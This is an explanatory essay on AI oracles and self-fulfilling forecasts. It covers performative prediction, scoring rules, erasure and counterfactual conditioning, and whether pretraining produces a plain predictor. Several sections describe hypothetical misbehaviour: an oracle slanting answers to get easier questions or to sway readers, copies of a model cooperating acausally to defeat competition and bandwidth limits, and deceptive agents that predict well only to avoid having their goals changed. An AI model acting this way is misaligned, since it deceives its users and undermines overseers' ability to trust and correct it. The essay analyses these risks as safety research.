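Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in ordinary applications. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant a high interest rate, and so raises the risk. They define two kinds of solution. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that its use produces. For the petrol forecast under squared error, 0 is optimal and 0.4 is stable.

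"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the model's influence. Under squared error, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2 and X = +1, the coin would land heads 70% of the time if the forecast had no influence. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the true probability once the forecast is made. The optimal forecast is 83%, but the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time.

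Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to the stable solution if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and a small change in the model causes only a sufficiently small change in the data. Each round, developers fit the best model to the data that the last model produced, and the remaining distance to the stable solution shrinks by at least a constant factor. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. They also prove that all stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data changes too abruptly. The distance between them depends on how strongly the model influences the data, and in the petrol example the influence is strong enough to put them 0.4 apart.

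Like the company forecasts, the petrol forecast drifts with retraining, from 0.3 towards 0.4. Repeated correction moves the bank-run forecast to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above 60%. Nobody has optimised for a bank run in the second case, but the harm to depositors is the same as if someone had.

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (January 2023), Treutlein and Hudson applied this distinction to oracles. A stop-gradient is an instruction that makes training treat some quantity as a constant. They suggest that a model trained on past text may have learned something similar: it matches its forecast to its beliefs about the world, but doesn't adjust the forecast to change the world. They describe this as a game between two parts of the model, one that moves the forecast towards the belief and one that updates the belief in light of the forecast. The game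 settles only at a fixed point, where the forecast and the belief agree.

How developers train on live forecasts matters for the same reason. Suppose the town's forecaster learns from each week's outcome. If training treats the outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it, the forecast approaches 0.4. If training instead tries various forecasts and reinforces those that scored well, as policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning do, it also rewards forecasts for their effect on the drivers, and under squared error the forecast approaches 0. Treutlein and Hudson add that the incentive to influence the outcome can return less obviously if developers compare several learning algorithms and keep the one with the best total score.

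They consider the first kind of oracle safer because it reports what it believes and doesn't choose among fixed points for a purpose of its own. They would still rather ask only about things the oracle can't influence.

Much of the later work on performative prediction has a different aim, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data they bring about. That may suit a company predicting traffic, but the model that does best by this measure, the performative optimum, is the outcome to avoid for an oracle. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove limits on how well a model generalises when people react to its predictions, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

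### What a scoring rule can and can't fix

If the scoring rule causes the problem, a better rule might remove it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed, in a model of yes-or-no forecasts, that strictly proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in the model. Oesterheld and colleagues asked how much of the problem any proper scoring rule could remove.

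They assume that the forecaster knows the response function f and the person choosing the scoring rule doesn't. Their first result is that for any strictly proper rule, and any report that gives every outcome some probability, there is a response function that makes that report the only fixed point even though another report scores better. This holds even if changing the forecast always changes the outcome probabilities by a smaller amount. And if the rule is twice differentiable and the response function is drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome no chance.

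The error has a limit that depends on L, the most that the outcome probabilities can change per unit of change in the forecast. Under squared error with two outcomes, the best-scoring report differs from the true probability by at most L/2. If L is below 1, the report differs from the fixed point by at most L/(2(1 − L)). For the petrol forecast, L is 0.5, so these limits are 0.25 and 0.5. The actual distances are 0.2 and 0.4.

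For two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if L has a known upper bound, but such rules are impractical. One of them increases the penalty for a small misreport exponentially as the forecast rises. To hold the petrol forecast's error to about 0.7 percentage points, it would have to penalise a small misport about 360 times as heavily near two-thirds as near one-half. A model trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has the same kind of imbalance. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point when there are several.

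With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the prediction only weakly influences the outcome, the best achievable limit on the error shrinks only in proportion to that influence. These results apply to text because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

They also measured the errors in simulations with five outcomes, using squared error as the scoring rule. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and got results for 948. On average, the best-scoring report was 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. Half of the errors were below 0.076. These results show that the errors needn't be tiny, but real readers may respond nothing like random linear functions, so the results can't be used to predict the size of the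 error in an actual forecast.

Another approach is to ask for a conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) starts from a case with no self-consistent forecast. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents one. A high forecast is then wrong because officials act and prevent the outbreak, and a low forecast is wrong because nobody acts and the outbreak comes. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it, whatever the officials do. The paper proves that if we know only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the variables it conditions on block every route from the forecast to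 the outcome.

Unfortunately, the forecaster can then influence which condition comes about, as traders can in a decision market. Suppose someone wants a project to succeed and can choose plan 1, which has a 50% chance of success, or plan 2, which has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, they choose plan 1, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If it falsely gives plan 1 a 20% chance, they choose plan 2, and its expected error drops to about 0.19. The false forecast goes undetected because nobody tries plan 1.

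Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this in general, even when the condition blocks every route. The proof covers both readers who always respond the same way to a given forecast and readers who might take any action after any forecast. It assumes only that a somewhat wrong forecast of an easy outcome can score better than a correct forecast of a hard one.

They also offer a way out, which is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true probability. In the petrol table, that means using the fourth column and ignoring the third, so 0.4 wins. The true probability is unknown, but an evaluator can estimate the squared gap from n outcomes under the same forecast by

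(ȳ − p)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1),

where ȳ is the share of cases in which the event happened. On average this equals the true squared gap for any n of at least 2. The forecaster then does best with any correct forecast, provided that one exists. It also has no reason to prefer 80/20 to 30/70, because the gap is zero for both.

The method works only if the same forecast applies to at least two independent cases that respond to it in the same way, such as several similar towns in one week. It can't be used for a question about a single election or research programme, which has only one outcome.

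### Making predictors compete

Hudson also uses forecasts for each possible action, but gets them from at least two predictors. Each predictor's score is its ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores, so the scores always add up to zero. A predictor gains nothing by steering people towards an outcome that is easy to predict, because that makes the question easier for the other predictors too.

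In the two-plan example with the log score, if both predictors falsely give plan 1 a 20% chance, the user picks plan 2 and each predictor scores zero. If one predictor instead tells the truth about plan 1, and the user believes the more favourable forecast for each plan, the user picks plan 1. The honest predictor's expected log score is then −0.69 and the liar's is −0.92. Relative to each other, the honest predictor gains 0.22 and the liar loses 0.22, so the shared lie is unstable.

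Hudson proves this for any finite set of actions and outcomes, provided that there are two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities, and that the user has a definite order of preference and believes the most favourable forecast for each action. In every equilibrium, the user takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that action. A user who doesn't want to rely on the most favourable forecasts can average the forecasts instead, if there are exactly two predictors and the user's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With more than two, averaging works if groups of predictors can change their reports together, or if the user occasionally leaves out one predictor at random.

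Another result shows that among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum scores have this property. Honest forecasts of this kind are therefore unlikely to arise by accident. The number of comparisons the user needs to find the best action grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. This matters because the actions must be described in detail, which means there are more of them to compare. A forecast that covers only the choice of restaurant, for example, can still influence the choice of dish.

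These guarantees mostly concern the action the user takes. To get strict honesty about other actions, the user must take those actions with some probability. The remedy from decision markets requires giving every action some chance of being taken, including terrible ones, but Hudson's lets the user limit randomisation to actions they would accept if they knew the truth.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. Hudson deliberately let the predictor learn from its effect on the user's choice during training. Without competition, the predictor became most accurate about whichever action the user took, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's benefit levelled off early. When predictors competed under a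 zero-sum score, accuracy kept improving on both measures, and so did the user's benefit.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Training against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as removing the predictor's influence from training. Training on two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced it faster and by more. The results are learning curves from a very small world, so they are evidence for the mechanism but not for using it with a large language model.

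One obvious weakness, which Hudson acknowledges, is the assumption that all predictors know the true probabilities. Using copies of one model raises another difficulty, because two copies that always give the same answer always score zero, whether the answer is true or false. The score rewards honesty only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed. Hudson's training enforces this, but a capable model that reasoned about its copies might not treat their answers as fixed when deployed.

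### What language-model forecasters do

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether language models take account of their own influence when they forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that researchers typically test forecasters on questions whose answers are already known, because waiting for new events takes months or years. A forecast made in 2025 can't change what happened in 2024, so an honest forecaster and a maximiser would score the same on these tests. The paper's detailed list of problems with them includes leaked answers, copied human forecasts and misleading metrics, but not self-influence.

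The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists forecasts that change their own outcomes among the field's open risks, and notes that published forecasts can do this in areas such as markets. Training methods could make this risk more pressing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) found that models learned better from prices on busy prediction markets than from final outcomes, which contain more luck. Training on old prices is harmless in this respect. But if traders read a model's live forecasts, the model could move the price it has to match long before it could move the event.

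The closest experimental result comes from models trained to predict their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that this training also changes the behaviour, so after one round a model's predictions may describe the model as it was before. This matches the petrol forecaster's first step from 0.3, where the forecast is right about a world it has since altered. The result doesn't show that the model anticipated the change.

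Researchers could test this fairly simply by asking a model the same question about a possible shortage twice, saying once that they will delete the answer unread and once that every driver in town will see it. A model that ignores its influence should give the same probability both times. If the answers differ, the researchers could repeat the test with simulated drivers whose reactions they control, to see whether the model moves towards the self-consistent forecast or past it to one that scores better. The prompt shouldn't include the formula p = 0.2 + 0.5p, since solving it on request only takes algebra.

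## Removing the predictor's influence from the predicted world

A user who doesn't know whether a model takes account of its own influence can try to describe a world that the model doesn't influence. For the petrol forecast, the aim is to get 0.3, the correct forecast if nobody reads it. The proposed conditions range from a single prediction that people ignored to a world with no powerful predictors. Stronger conditions remove more of the model's influence, but they describe a world less like the real one.

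### A promise to ignore the answer

The simplest approach is to condition the model on people having asked for a prediction and then not read it. Hubinger and colleagues advise against this because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the most likely explanation for an unread prediction might be that a deceptive AI has already taken over.

They prefer a condition that provides an innocent explanation for why the prediction went unread. People commit in advance to draw a number from a truly random source, such as a quantum device, and to ignore the prediction if a certain number comes up. The user then conditions the model on that number having come up. No AI can influence a truly random draw, so chance alone would explain the outcome. People should actually make this commitment, or at least be willing to, so that the model has no reason to treat it as unusual in the predicted world.

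This approach describes Armstrong's erasure event in a prompt, which weakens it because a prompt can only show a record of the draw. The model may assign some probability to a deceptive AI having tampered with the device, or having tricked people into trusting a device that wasn't random. How much this matters depends on how rare the number is, and the calculation is the same as for a malign author.

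Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an AI that would force the result. Given that result, the probability of tampering is 9% if an honest draw produces it one time in 1,000, but only 0.02% if an honest draw produces it half the time. A user who relies on this condition should therefore choose a result that an honest draw often produces. However, half the predictions would then go unread, and asking the same question again would defeat the purpose of ignoring the first answer.

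A rare number might also make people in the predicted world behave quite differently, because it gives them evidence that they are in a simulation. They see a result that would almost never happen in reality but is certain in a simulation run to get a prediction. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, seeing the result should multiply their odds of being in a simulation by up to 1,000, whereas a result with an even chance can at most double those odds.

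An oracle trained on real erasures depends much less on such guesses, because its training penalised forecasts that wrongly attributed the signal to tampering. But real erasures don't rule out every expectation of tampering. Wei Dai suggests that an oracle might expect a hostile AI or an unfriendly government to gain control of its training signal. The oracle might then give whatever answer that party would reward, even though the device had worked as intended until then.

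### Leaving the predictor out

A stronger condition is that the predictor doesn't exist in the world it predicts, so there is no output to read or ignore. But people in that world still want answers, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains how this leads them to build a replacement.

When people ask an oracle an important question, that is evidence that they want an oracle to answer it. An oracle predicting a world without itself therefore predicts that people will build another oracle and ask that one. If the replacement also predicts a world without itself, it predicts a further replacement, and so on. Each oracle reports what happens once people have read the next one's answer. In the petrol example, the forecast is 0.35 with one replacement and 0.375 with two, and as the chain gets longer it approaches 0.4, the self-fulfilling forecast that the condition was supposed to exclude.

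The obvious fix is to condition on a world in which nobody can build a powerful predictor. Hubinger and colleagues also arrive at this condition, but extend it to exclude all powerful AI systems. This is stricter than their condition for the problem of who wrote a text, where excluding malign AI is enough. A user would need the same disasters and shortages that halt AI progress, and they would make this world just as improbable. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about conditions in which people merely ignore the predictor's output, but somewhat more hopeful about this one.

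Predicting such a world doesn't help with every question. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that the world might still produce useful alignment research, but wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. A forecast of chip prices would also be of little use, because it would leave out the AI companies that buy so many chips.

It is also hard to say which systems the condition should exclude. Ordinary trading programs already make forecasts that come true because other programs act on them, as in a flash crash, when prices collapse within minutes. People do the same without machines when they inflate an asset bubble. Predictive ability comes in degrees, so any cut-off will exclude some harmless systems and leave some that can still transmit influence.

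### A simple forecaster in its place

Most of these difficulties arise because the counterfactual world has no oracle. The same post therefore suggests replacing the oracle in that world with a much simpler forecaster that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The oracle then predicts what would happen if people read the simple forecaster's answer instead of its own. Because people in that world already have a forecaster, they have less reason to build another, and their world stays close to the real world.

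The fixed answer also ends the regress. Suppose the replacement announcement in the petrol town always gives the probability of a shortage as 0.5. Drivers react, the true probability becomes 0.45, and the oracle reports 0.45. It can't change this result by changing its own forecast. But the result depends on the replacement the designers chose. An announcement of 0 would give 0.2, and an announcement of 1 would give 0.7. In this town the oracle's answer is always half as far from the self-consistent forecast of 0.4 as the replacement is, so a sensible replacement gives a useful forecast. If changing the announcement shifted the true probability by more than the change in the announcement, the error would grow instead.

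The designers must choose the oracle's replacement themselves, since an oracle that could choose it would regain its influence. Hubinger and colleagues raise a related worry that a model might, on its own, cut off the endless sequence of predictions about predictions by assuming some distribution over predictors' outputs. This isn't necessarily dangerous, but nobody would know which distribution the model had assumed.

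### Oracles that read each other

All of these conditions concern one predictor, but real forecasters work alongside others. In the simplest case, with two oracles, Armstrong and O'Rourke warned operators not to consult the second oracle after the first one's answer had been erased. Let F be the outcome being predicted, and let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the two oracles' answers. The operators want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when nobody has read either answer. But the first oracle reports 𝔼(F | E₁), which includes people's reaction to the second oracle's answer if they read it.

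*Underspecification of Oracle AI* extends this to two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, which each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the price will be 100 if buyers see no forecast, and 60 + 0.5q if they see forecasts that average q. OpenAI's oracle predicts the price if nobody reads its own forecast but buyers do read DeepMind's. If DeepMind's oracle forecasts 100, OpenAI's forecasts 110. DeepMind's oracle, which works the same way, then moves to 115, and OpenAI's to 117.5. The forecasts stop changing only when both are 120, the solution to p = 60 + 0.5p.

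Together, the two oracles reached the fixed point, the same number that a single oracle searching for a self-fulfilling forecast would have produced. Neither was searching for one, and each correctly excluded its own effect on buyers. They reached it because each oracle's forecast supplied the influence that the other had left out.

If each company independently hides one forecast in a thousand, DeepMind's forecast is also hidden in only a thousandth of the cases that train OpenAI's oracle. These cases hardly help, and the forecasts settle at about 119.96 instead of 120. If one shared random draw determines when both forecasts are hidden, each oracle learns only from cases in which buyers saw neither, and both forecast 100. Armstrong's proposal to hide every oracle's answers at once would therefore work here, but it requires rival companies to agree on a random number and withhold their forecasts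 at the same time.

Oracles that assume they don't exist have a similar problem. With n of them, each predicts a world that contains the other n − 1. In the chip example, a single such oracle forecasts 100, but each oracle forecasts 110 if there are two, 115 if there are three and 118.75 if there are five. The more oracles there are, the less it matters that any one of them is missing.

Even a company with only one oracle can run into this. Its staff want an answer to every question, so after an erasure they may ask again in different words. The first forecast is then scored against a world in which people have read the oracle's forecast on the same topic. Answers to related questions can also leak a hidden forecast. If the operators hide a forecast of chip prices but publish one of a chip maker's profits, buyers can work out much of the hidden forecast. Training on such cases pushes the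 oracle towards fixed points again.

### Blindness to consequences

The chip example shows that predicting a world without one's own influence is different from having no influence to exploit. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* draws two separate distinctions. An oracle is counterfactual if it predicts a world that its prediction can't affect, and factual if it predicts the real one. It is consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world, and consequence-aware if it takes such connections into account.

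| | Consequence-aware | Consequence-blind |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | Can choose the forecast that makes the world easiest to predict | May reach a fixed point without choosing it for a purpose |
| **Counterfactual** | Can still shape its answer for its effect on real readers | Has no reason to steer either world |

A factual, consequence-aware oracle is the familiar danger, because it can pick whichever self-fulfilling forecast scores best.

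A factual, consequence-blind oracle may have complete information about the machine it runs on, except for the fact that it is that machine. To answer the question about the petrol stations, it has to predict what "the town's oracle" will announce, and that oracle has to make the same prediction. A capable system might solve this by finding the forecast, 0.4, at which all the copies agree. When several forecasts are consistent, as in a bank run, we don't know which one it would find, but it wouldn't choose one to serve a goal. Replacing the oracle's answer in the predicted world with a simple forecaster's answer gives the prediction a unique result.

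People most easily overlook the combination in which an oracle is counterfactual but consequence-aware. The post compares it to someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. They know the fight is imaginary, but they may still choose the answer that will impress their friends. An oracle could likewise choose its description of an imaginary world to influence the people reading it. For instance, it could distort today's answer to get easier questions tomorrow.

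According to the post, predicting a counterfactual world makes an oracle safer only insofar as it makes the oracle consequence-blind. This seems right for an oracle with its own aims. For a model that only reports its beliefs, the choice of world still matters because it determines whether the model reports a probability of 0.3 or 0.4.

Designers could put the counterfactual in the oracle's goal or in its beliefs. In the first case, the oracle has an accurate picture of reality, including itself, and uses it to predict a world in which nobody reads the answer. Training on erasures aims to produce this kind of oracle. In the second, the oracle believes that it is predicting reality but doesn't know that people will see its predictions, which would make it consequence-blind. But designers would have to find and remove the relevant knowledge inside the model, or censor its training data so thoroughly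 that it could never work out that it exists. Even a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough for it to work this out. One commenter distrusted designs that damage an AI's reasoning, seeing them as unnatural and likely to break, and preferred to give the system an odd goal.

### Influence through similar models

An oracle can affect the world even if nobody reads its answer and nobody asks again. Hubinger and colleagues point out that another AI might predict what the oracle would have answered, and people might read that prediction. The hidden answer would then affect the world without any information leaking out of the oracle's box, since the second AI worked out the answer for itself.

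The second AI doesn't have to think about the first, either. Developers train many models on similar data with similar methods, so a model may conclude that others will answer much as it does. It could then choose a self-fulfilling forecast because it expects the others to publish the same forecast and make it come true. This works even if the model itself is absent from the predicted world. It also works when the model predicts the past, if similar models already existed then.

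Whether a model reasons like this depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to evaluate its options. A causal decision theory counts only the effects of the choice itself, while an acausal one also counts what the choice implies about others who reason in the same way. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes consequence-blindness as a "lonely" causal decision theory. The oracle ignores its resemblance to other models because the theory is causal, and it ignores its effect on other agents because the theory is lonely. Its predictions can affect the world only through those agents.

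A myopic oracle, which optimizes only the accuracy of its current prediction, might still cooperate with other models. Suppose two copies of an oracle answer different questions. Each can slant its answer in a way that loses it 1 point of accuracy but makes the other's question easier, which gains the other 3 points. If a copy treats the other's answer as fixed, slanting only loses it a point, so it answers honestly. If it assumes that both copies will decide alike, it compares both answering honestly with both slanting. Slanting leaves it 2 points ahead on its own question, so it slants. The copies may also be the same oracle at different times. According to the post, this is most likely when the oracle expects more questions before the current one resolves.

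This kind of reasoning would undermine Hudson's competition between copies of one model. *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* extends the objection to low-bandwidth oracles, which can only choose from a short list of safe answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already noted that a limit that makes one oracle safe doesn't guarantee that several are safe together. An oracle restricted to five bits can send 32 different messages, but two such oracles can send 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous. Their remedy was to settle one oracle's reward completely before running the next.

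Training on old data neither rewards nor punishes this kind of reasoning, as with a model's direct influence. The argument therefore shows that myopia isn't a guarantee, but not that current models reason this way.

### If nobody could ever read an oracle

A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggested having the model predict a world in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers. People there would have no reason to build a second oracle, because it would be as useless as the first. That world would also differ less from ours than one in which oracles are impossible.

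Another reader replied that people who got no answer from their oracle would build one that worked. This is a good objection if the condition covers only one oracle, but the commenter explained that the condition was meant to cover all of them, as though it were a law of nature. The other reader had already noted that covering every oracle would require something like a logical counterfactual, that is, reasoning about what would follow if a fact of logic or mathematics were different.

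*hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* includes a thought experiment about a detailed simulation of the world. Whenever anything in the simulation computes the millionth digit of pi, somebody pauses it and changes the result to 7. Mathematics books in the simulation would then give the digit as 7 and include it in their counts of sevens. Somebody could remove the oracles' influence in the same way, by blanking out every oracle's answer just before anyone read it.

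If a model could predict under this condition, it would solve more than the vacuum. The chip buyers would see neither forecast, and a model's resemblance to other oracles wouldn't matter because none of their answers would have any effect. But the condition still has to distinguish oracles from ordinary forecasting programs, and it is very hard to express in a prompt. A document can report that people have never managed to read an oracle's answer, but it can't show that a law of nature prevents them, and a model would probably treat such a report as science fiction.

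### Keeping the influence but removing the choice

Two proposals from 2026 accept that people will read the forecast. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the "Scientist AI" idea and restricts how the predictor is trained. The training is consequence-invariant, meaning that developers never use the effects of a published prediction as a signal to change the predictor. They fit the model to a fixed dataset and may not choose between saved versions by how well they did in live use. Events after publication can enter the data for a later model, but only as ordinary observations.

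The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own forecasts. In the petrol town, it could estimate that printing 0 leads to a probability of 0.2 and that printing 0.4 leads to 0.4. A separate program then decides what to publish, using written rules that people can inspect. If several forecasts would each be accurate once published, the program might choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. For example, if a bank's chance of a run would match a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the program would publish 10%.

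This rule is something developers can actually follow, but it constrains the training and not the model that comes out. Pretraining on old text already comes close to meeting it, and that leaves open how a model will behave once people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply with a bound. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

C · R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such answers. The conclusion depends on those two arguments, since the paper doesn't measure either number in a trained model. It also covers only large, coordinated harms and a single predictor. A slight slant in one forecast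 falls outside it, and so do the two companies with their chip prices.

Heitzig would replace the single forecast with a range, which the oracle finds by a fixed rule. Whichever number in the range a reader adopts, the resulting probability must also lie in the range. The petrol forecast starts from 0.3, the probability if the oracle gives no answer. If readers adopt 0.3, the probability becomes 0.35. If they adopt 0.35, it becomes 0.375, and so on towards 0.4. The oracle reports the smallest interval that contains all of these, 0.3 to 0.4. This range runs from the baseline that an official would want to the self-consistent forecast that a driver would want.

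This simple result requires that a higher forecast never lowers the probability, and that the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to the numbers in it. The result is less satisfying when there are several fixed points. In a fuller version of Heitzig's startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true. The smallest consistent answer includes 0.1 but leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. A variant that treats all three equally reports the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives the founder very little information. The designers choose between these two rules in advance, so the oracle has no choice left to make.

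### Which conditions training can teach

Developers can train a model to predict what happens if its answer is erased, because they can actually erase answers. They can also train for the random-number commitment if people carry it out. If a model predicts next month's forum posts, a random draw could decide which predictions stay hidden, and developers could train the model only on those. The condition would then actually occur instead of only being described, but developers would have to wait a month and give up the use of the hidden predictions. A shared draw could cover several companies' models if the companies agreed to it.

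It also seems possible to train an oracle using the replacement forecaster. At random times, the newspaper could print the simple forecaster's number instead of the oracle's, and developers could score the oracle's hidden forecast against what happened. Readers would lose less than with an erasure, since they would still get a forecast. This method has the same weakness as erasure when other oracles are also publishing.

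*Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that preventing fixed points between oracles requires them to predict a world where oracles are impossible, and that nobody knows how to train for this. Developers cannot arrange for a few randomly chosen questions to resolve in such a world. Assuming a law that no oracle's answer is ever readable has the same drawback. Nobody knows how to train directly for consequence-blindness either. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could control which decision theory a model learns, or even that "decision theory" is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions.

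The conditions that can be trained therefore leave some of the predictor's influence, while those that would remove it can only be described to a model, which may misread the description. A world without powerful AI is the better condition for a request such as alignment research, but it would be a poor one for predicting chip prices, where the companies would do better to agree on a shared draw.

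## Checking that the trained model is a predictor

The conditions described so far work only if the model is a predictor. An agent with its own aims could read a prompt about a world without AI, work out what its users hoped to find there, and write whatever served its aims. Its text might look the same as a predictor's. Anyone who relies on conditioning therefore needs reason to think that pretraining produces a predictor and that the model remains one after later training.

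### The simplicity argument

Hubinger and colleagues list several kinds of system that could predict text extremely well. The system might only predict. It might instead be an agent whose goal is a low total error, which would give a poor answer now to get easier questions later. Or it might be a deceptive agent with an unrelated goal, such as power, that predicts well during training only so that training doesn't change that goal. All of them could have the same loss, so we can't tell them apart by how accurately they predict.

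Their argument for the plain predictor starts from the idea that training tends to find solutions that take little information to encode. Any system this capable needs a detailed model of the world, which takes up most of the encoding whatever the system's goal is, so the difference in length comes from the goal. A goal like "satisfy human preferences" is long even for a system with perfect knowledge of the world, because it has to specify which facts count as preferences. A deceptive agent can instead have a very short goal and work out during training what its trainers want to see. But "predict the data" is already about as short as a goal can be, so with pretraining the deceptive agent's encoding is at most slightly shorter.

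Whether a model becomes deceptive also depends on the order in which it learns things. If the intended goal is complicated, a model may learn what its trainers want before its own goal matches, which gives it a reason to pretend that the two already match. A simple goal leaves less time for this to happen. Pretraining also scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't directly reward a model for pursuing long-term goals, and knowledge of its own situation does little to improve its predictions at first.

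The last two points get weaker as models improve. A model that predicts people has to represent long-term planning, and training could lead it to use the same machinery for its own planning. Self-knowledge eventually also helps a model predict some text, such as papers about language models.

Nobody has measured the description lengths in this argument, and a trained network may not hold its goal precisely enough for a difference of a few bits to matter. The main support since 2023 is that pretrained models have kept behaving like predictors as they got larger. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger cites this and lowers his probability that pretraining alone causes a catastrophic problem from 5–10% to 1–5%. A successfully deceptive model would have behaved the same way, so his estimate still depends partly on the original argument.

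### The data source has to be encoded too

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a text predictor also needs a rule for which text to predict. This rule maps the state of the world to what the predictor's "camera" would record. It has to cover cases that never came up in training, such as a world where several collections of the same pages exist, or where nobody is left to collect any.

The shortest rule for a predictor may be to store almost nothing and consider every process that could have produced the data, weighted by plausibility. A model that does this is called a general inductor. A predictor with a fixed physical camera, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", needs a longer rule. A deceptive agent doesn't have to store a rule about the data, because it can work out which one best serves its aims.

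This could restore the deceptive agent's advantage. But that agent also needs something like a camera to measure progress toward its own goal. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, needs some way of counting them. The comparison therefore depends on whether the real data source or the measure of some other goal is easier to describe, and nobody knows which is. Developers can at least make their data source easier to describe, for example by using a fixed list of websites instead of combining many crawls, filters and machine-written documents.

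### If the data might come from a simulation

The general inductor has a further weakness. Its data could have come from the real internet or from a simulation of our world in which somebody feeds the model the same text. Both explanations fit everything the model has read, but whoever runs the simulation can choose any text to show it next. If the model gives the simulation enough weight, it predicts what it expects the simulator to show.

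Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. The name refers to anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's position as an observer, and is unrelated to the company Anthropic. A future malign AI could run many such simulations to influence predictions made today. It would not need to interact with the real model, as long as the model predicts that someone will run the simulations.

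A model might think from the start that it is probably in a simulation, or an improbable prompt might convince it. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to being in a simulation whose creator would certainly show it the prompt. If the prompt describes something with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in reality, the probability of a simulation rises to about 1%. If the real chance is 1 in 100,000, it rises to 50%. The same calculation applies to a malign author, and the possibility of a simulation sets a second limit on how improbable a safe condition can be.

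The remedies for malign authors don't work against simulations. A prompt about a solar flare that destroyed the chip factories makes an AI author less likely, but a simulation can include that solar flare. Training only on text from before 1913 also makes an AI author less likely, but a simulated library from 1913 would contain the same books as the real one. A condition makes a simulation less likely only if a simulator is less likely than reality to produce it, and a simulator who wants to go unnoticed can produce whatever reality would. The user can keep a simulation from seeming more likely by choosing more probable conditions, but those are less useful.

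The remedy therefore has to be in the model. The model might never represent the possibility of a simulation, since that doesn't improve its predictions in training, but a model that searches very generally for explanations would find it anyway. Or it might consider the possibility and refuse to be influenced, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail, but that would make it more like an agent, which the approach is meant to avoid. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that real confidence would probably require looking inside the model to see how it represents its data source.

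All of this is theoretical. The closest example is the Gemini models that described real search results as a simulation, but their mistake was about a single conversation rather than the source of everything they had learned.

### Fine-tuning as a way of setting conditions

Most people use models that developers have fine-tuned, often with reinforcement learning, and it is less clear that these models are still predictors. One possible answer, which Hubinger and colleagues take from earlier work by Jermyn, is that fine-tuning just conditions the model further, as a prompt does. A prompt can only fix particular words, so it can't require that a text contain no violence anywhere, but a reward can favour every text that meets that requirement.

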